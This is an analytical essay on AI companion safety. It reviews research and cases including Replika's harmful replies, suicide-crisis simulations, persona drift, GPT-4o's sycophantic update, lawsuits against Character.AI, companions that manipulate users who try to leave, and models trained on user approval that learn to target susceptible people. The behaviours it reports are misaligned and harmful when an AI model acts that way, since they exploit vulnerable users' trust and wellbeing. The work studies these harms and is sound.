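| Type of behaviour | Share of harmful cases | Example |
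|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user says their daughter was bullied |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Claiming that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling a user "You're a failure" |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Saying there is nothing wrong with drinking, in a chat about alcohol |
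| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has spied on someone |

The harmful excerpts make up 29.3% of the collection, but this is not Replika's failure rate, because people post the conversations that delight or upset them. Some users also set out to provoke the bot, as in a popular challenge where they gave it imaginary weapons to see what it would do. The researchers classified only 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harm in 454 of them, or 22.7%. GPT-4o classified the rest and flagged a noticeably higher share, so it may have overcounted harm. Most of the excerpts also date from before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

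Zhang and colleagues distinguish four roles a companion bot can play in harmful behaviour, according to who started it and how directly the bot took part. A *perpetrator* starts the harm and carries it out, as when Replika insulted a user without provocation. An *instigator* brings up a harmful activity for the user to join, as when Replika entered a role-play carrying beer and cocaine. In the other two roles, the user starts the behaviour. A *facilitator* helps, as when Replika offered to help a user drink heavily. An *enabler* approves or fails to object, as when Replika replied with enthusiasm to a user who described wanting to jump from a tall building.

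These roles call for different precautions. A company can reduce unprovoked insults by cleaning up its training data and checking what the bot writes. To avoid enabling harm, the software has to interpret what the user means, because a reply like "do your best", which suits someone with an exam tomorrow, is terrible for someone planning suicide. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often Replika played each role, so their study can't show which precaution would prevent more harm.

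Replika's possessive and manipulative replies are examples of *relational harm*, which arises within or through a relationship with an AI. In one reply, Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. Zhang and colleagues worry that such behaviour could damage users' relationships with other people and their ability to form new ones, but excerpts posted online can't show whether it did.

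### Situations that tests miss

Testing for rare failures takes many trials. To be 95% confident that dangerous replies are rarer than one in 100,000, a maker would need about 300,000 independent test replies with no failures. Even that would be weak evidence about real use unless the test messages resembled those users send.

Many tests don't resemble real conversations. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that evaluations often consist of one message in which the user clearly states a mental health problem. Real users may mention sleeping badly, then losing a job, then giving away a dog. A model that responds well to an open statement of distress can miss the same distress when it emerges gradually.

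Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, used longer conversations in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model play six people of different ages who were thinking about or planning suicide. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked harmful behaviour in the replies, such as playing down the risk or taking the place of human contact.

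Replika and the Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for the general assistants. Among the general assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, the same as the best companion. When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companions became more likely to glorify it, encourage the next step or give information about methods. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. Failures in a crisis are therefore far more common than the one in 100,000 in the example.

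The accuracy of the judging model's labels is less certain, because six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the transcripts. Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites research in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because their clinical approaches prioritised different things, such as safety or keeping the person engaged. One of the three Character.AI characters was also designed to be a bully. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1.4 to 15.1, and even the companion with the fewest flagged behaviours averaged 12.0.

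In another simulation, the share of harmful replies varied widely with the subject. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine simulated users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and connected them to paid Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. The conversations began with introductory chat so that the companion would know something about its user. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The share rose to 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol, and to 62.5% when those with eating disorders talked about compensating for what they had eaten. Each scenario had at most 15 turns, so these two figures are based on few replies, but they suggest that an average over all subjects would greatly understate the risk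 to someone with an eating disorder.

Tests of this kind are still short compared with a user's relationship with a companion. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compares companions' safety in dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns, with 1,300 dialogues of each length, and hides the purpose of the test from the model. Seven turns might take a user five minutes, but some users talk to the same companion for years.

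Before release, makers can run longer simulated conversations and test the finished companion, with its persona and memory, rather than the bare model. A company like Character.AI, which hosts tens of millions of user-written characters, can't test each one, but it could run the same crisis check on all of them, whatever instructions their creators wrote.

### Drift in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions". The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said this may happen because parts of the model's safety training degrade as a conversation grows.

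Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined what happens inside a model when its behaviour changes in this way. Companies train chatbots to play a helpful character that Lu and colleagues call the Assistant. The researchers had three freely available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions as the Assistant and as 275 other characters, such as a tutor, a bard and a ghost. They recorded the models' *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, and averaged them for each character. The assistant axis is the difference between two averages:

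*v* = average activation as the Assistant − average activation as other characters.

Measuring an activation along this axis gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to the Assistant and low when it is closer to other characters.

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen promised to be with a user forever as the user cut off everyone else. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

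The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift in these models therefore looks more like a response to the latest message than a gradual decline over the conversation. This helps explain why a user in crisis can't count on independent replies, since each new message about despair moves the model in the same direction. It also suggests that starting a new chat gives limited protection if the user opens it with the same kind of message.

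The length of a conversation may matter in other ways too. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models followed a persona less faithfully after a few turns because their attention to the initial instructions weakened. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that none of the studies it reviews isolates the effect of spreading the same signs of distress over an otherwise identical conversation, so it is unknown how much of the danger comes from length itself.

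Distance from the Assistant is only a moderate predictor of harm. In Qwen, the correlation between a model's position relative to the Assistant and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Makers of companions deliberately move them away from the Assistant. An affectionate girlfriend persona isn't dangerous merely because it is unlike the Assistant, but it may lack some of the Assistant's restraint.

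Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift, with a method they call *activation capping*. At several layers of the model, software changes each activation *h* to

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis, with *v* scaled to length one, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the model has slipped to 3, the formula moves it back to 5. If the model is already at 6, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% when the researchers used role-play prompts to try to get around the models' rules, and the models did no worse on tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models suggested contact with other people.

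This is promising, although the experiment used simulated users and did not test the most advanced models. A companion maker would face a conflict of interest, because holding the model near the Assistant could weaken the personality that customers pay for. The maker could instead measure the companion's own normal range and keep it within that range, but this would preserve any tendency to flatter that the persona had from the start.

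OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry earlier warning signs into later chats. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It had earlier reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so nearly one test in 20 may still have failed.

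### Change after an update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

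OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like improvements. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

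A hypothetical calculation shows how a modest change in training can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose that the main signal gives an agreeable reply 0.1 points less than an honest one, while users' ratings give it 0.3 points more. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, the agreeable reply's overall advantage is

−0.1 + 0.3*w*.

The agreeable reply has a negative advantage when *w* is 0.2 and a positive one when *w* is 0.5. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the formula for training on human ratings gives the agreeable reply a probability of 40% in the first case and 62% in the second.

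Staged release did not prevent the mistake. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's required pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, and it went ahead. A trial on a small share of users protects everyone else only if the company measures the right thing, and users' approval is a poor measure of sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the usual measurements look good.

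Deliberate updates can also surprise users. Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, after complaints about unwanted sexual advances, and restored it for some users a month later. Zhang and colleagues note that such changes can distress people attached to a companion. Companies could reduce the surprise by announcing changes and letting users keep the old version for a while, unless that version is dangerous.

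### The cases against Character.AI

The best-known case involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who formed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, settled with her in January 2026, so no trial court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Liao and colleagues nevertheless write that the chatbot encouraged the boy to kill himself, as though this were established.

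Also in January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety*. Attorney General Russell Coleman accused the company of putting profit before children's safety, and his office linked the platform to the deaths of Setzer and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. Character.AI replied that safety was its highest priority and that it had already stopped Americans under 18 from having open-ended chats, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

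Many of Kentucky's specific allegations were secret until October 7, 2026, when Coleman filed an unredacted version of the suit. The state says the conversations described in the suit took place in 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user's appearance and recommended starving to lose weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The suit also cites a March 2025 email to the company's help centre, in which a user complained that a chatbot had become aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

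These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports that the circumstances in which the chats arose are unclear. The filing doesn't give every user's age, but it alleges that at least some were children. It matters a great deal whether a child was confiding in a friendly character, an adult had chosen an insulting one, or an investigator was testing the system. If the email is authentic, someone told the company about this sort of reply at the time, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

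### Robots and toys

The same failures can cause new kinds of harm when a companion has a body. A toy with a built-in chatbot can give a child as bad an answer as an app can, and if the toy only speaks, parents have no transcript to read afterwards. A household robot whose movements depend on a language model could make a physical mistake, such as handing a child something hot. A text filter can't detect whether a robot's arm is moving too fast near someone's face. Robots therefore need limits on speed and force that work independently of the model, so that an error by the model makes the robot stop rather than hit someone. Robot updates also need physical testing, because a change that is harmless in conversation may make a robot's movements unsafe.

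### Are the failures predictable?

Calling these failures unpredictable may excuse companies too easily. A company that trains a model to please people, tells it to stay in character and offers it to lonely users could expect it to agree with things it shouldn't.

The tests largely support this view. Juneja and Lomidze used software to classify the main emotion in each of Replika's replies, and found curiosity in 39.8% and caring in 20.7%, while disapproval and disappointment were nearly absent. Replika often went along with what a user said about self-harm or violent fantasies without trying to redirect them, and the researchers saw a similar pattern of uncritical sympathy on Character.AI. The companion's design encouraged such replies, where a friend would have objected. The April 2025 update also fits this view, since training on approval produced approval-seeking replies. So do the wide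 differences between products in Liao and colleagues' test, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Replika would have given dangerous replies at similar rates if those replies were simply bad luck.

Trying to please the user or play a caring persona doesn't explain every failure. In the Replika study, disregard for the user's feelings and verbal abuse together made up about a fifth of harmful cases, and neither is an obvious way to please anyone. Replika once told a user who wanted to talk about feelings that it would rather not. A caring persona doesn't explain that reply, but ordinary error or bad training data might. On Character.AI, some abuse could still come from staying in character, because users can write hostile characters and others can choose to talk to them.

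The most dangerous failures are therefore foreseeable, as the objection holds, even though nobody can predict the particular reply. Similarly, an insurer knows that wet roads cause crashes without knowing which driver will crash. Foreseeable harm can still be a malfunction if neither the maker nor the user intended it, but foreseeability changes how much a company can reasonably do in advance.

If bad replies were only due to chance, filters and a lower temperature would be the main remedy. If they result from training a model to please, the company has to change what it rewards. If they result from staying in character, the company needs a rule that overrides the persona when someone's life may be at risk. Such a rule has drawbacks. People often find prepared crisis messages scripted and insincere, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Someone who has just confided in a companion may also take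 a sudden change of voice as rejection. A companion could keep its familiar tone while it stops agreeing, asks directly about suicide and helps the person reach someone who can come in person.

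## Asymmetric dependence and who can exploit it

A companion that never gives a dangerous reply can still leave its user in a weak position through *asymmetric dependence*, in which the user needs the companion but neither the companion nor its maker needs that user. Suppose a widower talks to the same companion every evening for two years. He would miss it badly if it vanished, but if he left, the companion would not miss him and its maker would lose one subscription out of perhaps a million. The maker needs customers as a group, but it can do without any one of them.

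In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish emotional from material dependence on AI assistants. They describe emotional dependence as making it hard or impossible for someone to part with a system, unlike harmless attachment such as a child's fondness for a toy. With material dependence, giving up the system would cause practical problems, as it would for a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to get around a city and so never registers for a support programme. Companions mostly create emotional dependence, but someone who has let other friendships lapse may also have nobody else to ask for practical help.

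### Four asymmetries

The parties differ in how much they need each other, what they know about each other, how freely they can leave and how much control they have over the terms. These inequalities usually occur together, but not always. For example, someone who runs a freely available model on her own computer sets the terms, but she may need the companion as much as a subscriber does.

A companion's maker can keep everything a user confides, while the user sees only the persona. Users can easily overlook this inequality because a companion can seem so open about itself. Yun and colleagues let participants decide when each chat with the companion Day began and ended, but hid its strategy until afterwards. Users who do suspect an influence can't easily trace its source, because the same transcript could support different explanations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic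 Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users considered flattery a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged, while a few thought it was a side effect of training on human ratings.

A user can delete a companion app in seconds and the company can shut it down, but the user may grieve when the relationship ends, while the company loses a little revenue or even saves money. Part of the companion's appeal is that it can't leave, but the company can end the relationship without consulting the user.

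Control over the terms of the relationship is harder to judge, because users have a lot of control inside the conversation. *Servant by default?*, a 2023 study of 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Alexa, found that they saw the relationship more as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. That impression is partly accurate, since a user can tell a companion to be funnier, but the user doesn't decide what it costs, how much it remembers or whether it will exist next year. This imbalance fits a definition of power that Manzini and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Seth Lazar, in which one party can make decisions that affect the other's interests without facing comparable consequences.

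### Doctors, parents and celebrities

People accept great inequality in some relationships, so inequality can't be enough to condemn companions. Three familiar cases help to show what else matters.

| | Patient and doctor | Child and parent | Fan and celebrity | User and companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The patient needs treatment | The child needs almost everything, but parents also need their child | The celebrity needs fans only as a group | The maker needs users only as a group |
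| Knowledge of the other | The doctor learns intimate facts and must keep them confidential | The parent knows more at first | The fan knows far more about the celebrity than the reverse | The maker can store years of confidences |
| Freedom to leave | The patient can usually change doctors | Neither can easily leave, but the child grows up | The fan can leave, perhaps sadly | The user can leave at an emotional cost, and the maker can close the service |
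| Control over the terms | The doctor proposes and the patient consents | The parent decides, less so each year | The celebrity decides, but for all fans at once | The maker decides, and can adapt the companion to each user |

An AI companion has access to a user's secrets, as a doctor does, and is as indifferent to any one user as a celebrity is to any one fan, but it often lacks the safeguards that make either relationship tolerable. A doctor has more power than her patient, but she also has professional duties and can lose her licence. Parents usually love their children, and the inequality between them shrinks as the children grow up. Celebrities owe their fans much less, but they can also do less to them, because a singer who doesn't know a fan exists can't send him a message about his divorce.

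Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing some of those safeguards, such as the steps therapists take to keep an emotional distance while still being friendly. They claim that similar reasons for safeguards apply once people rely on a system for basic needs such as companionship, not that a therapist's duties transfer directly to AI developers.

It's also unclear which relationship's norms should apply. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) points out that people judge conduct by the role someone occupies, so a boss may give orders to an employee but not the reverse. A companion speaks to the user as a friend, but its maker is selling the user a product. Sellers may raise prices when demand is strong, but it would be cruel for a friend to charge someone more as they became lonelier.

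### What changes when a company sits behind the partner

*Emotional Reliance on AI* describes a workshop in which Cheong, Chen and colleagues asked thirteen researchers whether emotional reliance on AI differs fundamentally from earlier dependence on technology. Slightly more said no than yes. Those who said no pointed out that social media also profits from attention, and that lonely students were already more prone to compulsive gaming. Others thought that a system that adapts to one person and appears to return their feelings was fundamentally different.

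Thirteen workshop participants are too few to settle this, but both groups have a point. Companies have long made money from loneliness, but before AI companions they could not control how the other partner in an intimate relationship behaved. A record label can profit from a fan's devotion to a singer, but it can't make her remember the fan's birthday or replace her personality overnight.

The companion also has no independence from the company that runs it. A therapist who works for a clinic can refuse to keep patients in treatment longer than they need, and can report her employer. A model might also refuse such an instruction, but the company can retrain or replace it. The user's trust in the companion therefore gives no protection against the company, however kind the companion seems.

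Whoever controls a companion can exploit its users' dependence on it. A new owner could buy a struggling app whose users are already attached to their companions, and a government could press a company to slant what its companions tell people. Criminals can also seek people's attachment in order to defraud them.

### Four traits that may deepen dependence

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) analyse four traits in detail and mention fourteen more. They gathered candidates from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful. For each trait, they diagrammed how possible causes, such as commercial incentives, might produce it and how it might lead to harms such as reduced autonomy. They did not test these hypotheses.

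Their definition of harm is also demanding for makers. A companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, a companion that makes a lonely man happier could still harm him if a better design would have made him even happier. The standard is sensible for designers, but finding harm by it doesn't show that people would be better off without companions.

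*No natural endpoint.* Human relationships end when people move away, quarrel or die, but a relationship with an AI companion can continue indefinitely. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised he might one day stop talking to his companion and wondered who would look after her. They suspect that such guilt keeps people in relationships they would otherwise leave. One possible remedy is to copy Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left home. The researchers concede that the end of a human relationship also causes great suffering, so it isn't clear that an endless relationship is worse.

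*Vulnerability to product withdrawal.* A company may also end the relationship before the user is ready. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies for them. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to pay for keeping servers running, or a contractual duty to release the code. Whether a companion lasts too long, as with the previous trait, or not long enough, the complaint is that the user has no good way to bring the relationship to a close.

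*High attachment anxiety.* Some companions behave like an insecure partner who needs constant reassurance and resents the user's other relationships. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to the journalist Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married and really loved the chatbot. Replika users have reported companions that didn't want them to date anyone else. This behaviour could come from training for engagement or from stories of jealous lovers in the training data. Some users ask for it, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues think a better companion would tell its user to enjoy an evening with friends.

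*A tendency to make users protective.* A companion that expresses fear or suffering can make people want to defend it. In an experiment with a small humanoid robot called Nao, participants left it switched on more often when it objected to being turned off, and many gave compassion as a reason. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, lost his job in 2022 after he disclosed confidential information while campaigning for the rights of the company's chatbot LaMDA. The link between a machine's apparent distress and human protectiveness is therefore better supported than most others in the diagram, but these cases provide little evidence about whether the feeling would spread among millions of ordinary users.

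### How a companion can influence its user

Influence isn't always objectionable. Manzini and colleagues distinguish *rational persuasion*, which offers truthful and fair reasons, from *manipulation*, which exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and *coercion*, which leaves no acceptable alternative. A companion might persuade a user to drink less by pointing out that she sleeps badly after wine. It might manipulate her by making her feel guilty about logging off. If she couldn't bear to lose the companion, the company could come close to coercing her by doubling the price.

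There is good evidence of manipulation when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often users do so. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so the users who talk longest are also the most likely to signal to a company that they are about to leave.

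The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the software sent a standard farewell, and two coders classified the companion's reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
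| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure for "1,200 real farewells". A model wrote the user's side of the conversations, and the 1,200 include Flourish, which lowers the average to about 31%. The figure is a share of replies to farewells, not of conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye as rarely as Flourish's users did, about 4% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell.

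The most common tactic, used in 34% of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user for an answer, or described grabbing the user's arm. Some hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, and a few continued the conversation as if the user hadn't mentioned leaving.

In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

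All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. After a neutral goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. When Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The reported increase in engagement, up to 14 times, looks very large because the starting figure is so close to zero, but the absolute increase is about three messages and 80 seconds.

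Curiosity explained much of the effect when Jessie hinted at a secret, while anger prompted replies to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight in the evening. Some of the difference between conditions may come from ordinary manners, because the manipulative lines all invite an answer and a neutral goodbye closes the conversation. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans would have been a useful third comparison.

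A further experiment fits less well with the idea that companions exploit dependence. The hint at a secret worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it exploits curiosity in near strangers. The study doesn't show how much harder leaving would be after two years. Guilt had no measurable effect, but the researchers expected none in a single short conversation, and guilt is the emotion that attachment seems most likely to strengthen.

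Customers may quit an app that manipulates them clumsily. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to quit, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion refused to let the user go, and 70 after it pleaded. It was 43, no worse than neutral, after the companion hinted at a secret, which was the tactic that held people longest. A company therefore can't count on complaints to reveal that tactic.

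The companies may not have planned all of this. The most effective tactic made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies, and a company tuning them to keep users talking would probably have used it more. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, instructions or something else. On apps with many characters, a melodramatic persona could explain some of them. Flourish's companion does let people go, but Flourish differs from the others in several ways that could explain this. It is a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Whatever the cause, a company that has read these results and leaves the replies in place has chosen to keep them.

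### Training on users' feedback

A model can also learn to exploit people without anyone writing manipulative lines for it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) studied the effects of training a model directly on users' approval. According to the summary in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), the model learns to target susceptible users, provided it can see the traits that make them susceptible.

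A hypothetical example shows why visible traits matter. Suppose that a manipulative reply earns one point more than an honest one from susceptible users, who make up a share *s* of the total, and 0.2 points less from everyone else. A model that can tell the two groups apart scores highest by manipulating the susceptible users and being honest with the rest, however few the susceptible ones are. A model that can't tell them apart has to treat everyone alike, and manipulation then changes its average score by

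*s* − 0.2(1 − *s*),

which is positive only if *s* is above one-sixth. Below that, training favours honesty towards everyone, and above it, manipulation of everyone.

A companion's memory can therefore make this kind of training more dangerous. The model can use a stored note that a user has been lonely since her divorce to comfort her, but also to predict which treatment she will reward. Tests with typical users would not reveal the problem, because the model would behave well with them.

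More recent work looks at subtler changes. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* examines whether training for satisfaction makes a model endorse people's conduct more readily in general, or makes it worse at judging who is at fault in a dispute. The difference matters because a developer could correct a general bias by making the model stricter, but that wouldn't help a model that had become worse at judging fault. The paper also cites 2026 research by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training a model to be warm, which a companion's maker can hardly avoid, made it more sycophantic about facts in emotional conversations.

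*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbot characters already in public use, describes models that predict whether a user will continue a chat or give a thumbs-up. The developers judged these signals unsuitable for direct training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so a chatbot trained on this signal could raise its score by flattering them.

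The developers kept the signals as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies. This milder use limits the pressure but doesn't remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that choosing the best of *N* replies pushes harder towards high scores as *N* grows. If one reply in ten is flattering and the score always favours flattery, choosing among eight candidates produces a flattering reply 57% of the time. The developers of *CharacterFlywheel* also limited how far a new model could exceed its rival on these scores, which guards against the extreme case.

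### Persuasion without attachment

Companions could also change what people believe or how they spend their money. Knox and colleagues note that language models have rivalled people at persuasion in experiments.

These results concern language models in general. Knox and colleagues expect companions to be even more persuasive, because they may know their users intimately and their users are attached to them. That seems likely, but it is another hypothesis. Attachment could also make people more alert, since a sudden request for money from a friend is a familiar warning sign. A gradual change in advice is more worrying, because a user would have no particular reason to question it.

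### When makers changed or withdrew companions

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 shows how much control a maker has over the terms of a user's relationship with a companion. Users described losing a best friend, or said their partner seemed to have had a lobotomy. Yet the change was technically small, since the app still worked and the companions kept their names and faces.

Luka, the company behind Replika, was under pressure from a regulator as well as from users who complained about the chatbot's sexual advances. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, citing its lack of age checks and the risk of unsuitable replies to children. The change therefore protected some people but hurt others. Luka could have reduced the harm by giving notice and an explanation, but no announcement would have satisfied everyone.

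Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023. Replika's users could protest and hope to get a feature back, but a company that has closed its service has little reason to listen. Dependence leaves users most vulnerable to closures like this, because small firms fail often and users can't simply transfer their attachment to a competitor's app. They would know that the new companion was a copy, even if it had the same name and manner.

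The largest case involved ChatGPT, a general assistant. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the main interface. Cheong and colleagues quote users who said they had lost their "only friend", and one who had called the model "mom". After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then removed it again in February 2026.

These reactions show that people experienced a loss, but we can't tell how common it was from posts by the most upset users. Most people probably noticed little beyond a new name in a menu. We also can't infer from the reactions whether companions improve or damage wellbeing over time, because people grieve even for things that were bad for them.

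### Can attachment keep an unsafe model running?

Knox and colleagues describe the *empathic shutdown problem*, which is whether people who care about an AI system would be willing to turn it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. AI safety researchers have long asked a related question, whether the system would allow people to turn it off. A company that withdrew an AI companion might face millions of customers who regard the withdrawal as the death of a friend.

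The protests over GPT-4o seem to fit this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. Customers had paid for a product, the company replaced it with one they liked less, and they complained. The economist Albert Hirschman called this *voice*, as opposed to *exit*, which means taking one's business elsewhere. People have campaigned in the same way for discontinued soft drinks. On this view, treating the protesters as victims of manipulation is insulting to them and convenient for the company, which can then dismiss a complaint about quality as a symptom of that manipulation.

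The two explanations differ in what would satisfy the user. An ordinary customer should be content with a refund or an equally good substitute, while an attached user wants that particular companion back. Someone who says she has lost a mother fits the second description. But many of the complaints could have come from people who simply preferred GPT-4o's writing, and even the attached users were entitled to object.

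Protest matters for safety if it delays the removal of something dangerous. The events of August 2025 are a poor test of this, because OpenAI was replacing an older product rather than responding to an emergency. OpenAI quickly withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025 for safety reasons, but users had known that version for only a few days. The closest case is Replika in 2023, when Luka removed a feature that had drawn complaints about harm, then partly restored it after attached users protested. Restoring it for some users might still have been a reasonable compromise.

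On this evidence, attached users can delay a withdrawal and make it harder, but they can't prevent it. OpenAI did eventually remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Even so, a six-month delay would mean about 260 more dangerous replies in the earlier example, where a million companions together give ten users a dangerous reply each week. A company could reduce the backlash to an emergency withdrawal by warning users before it makes commercial changes. Sudden withdrawals would then be rare, and users would have reason to believe the company's explanation for one.

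### Doesn't every close relationship involve dependence?

People depend on those they love, and the dependence is seldom equal. One spouse may earn all the money, or one friend may do most of the listening. A person who depended on nobody would be lonely, so it seems unreasonable to hold dependence against AI companions, which people often turn to because they have nobody else. Manzini and colleagues accept that people form unequal dependencies on each other, and that valuable relationships, such as those between parents and children, aren't fully reciprocal.

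The objection succeeds against the view that dependence is wrong in itself and against a demand for perfect reciprocity. Some users want a companion because it has no needs, and there is nothing shameful in a sick or exhausted person wanting comfort without having to give any back. Cheong and colleagues share Mahari and Pataranutaporn's worry that this habit will leave people dissatisfied with human friends. That may happen, but it would be a harmful effect of some companions, which researchers can look for, and not a reason to call the relationship wrong in itself.

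Dependence on an AI companion differs from dependence in a marriage because a company controls the companion. A wife who depends on her husband can still hurt him by leaving, and knowing this restrains him even when affection doesn't. Manzini and colleagues point out that an AI assistant is immune to a user's disappointment, anger and loss of respect, which ordinarily discourage people from treating someone badly. These reactions affect the company only when a great many users are angry at once. People also depend on other companies that would barely be affected by losing them, such as electricity suppliers, but one supplier's electricity is as good as another's, and regulators often limit what a supplier can charge or when it can cut someone off.

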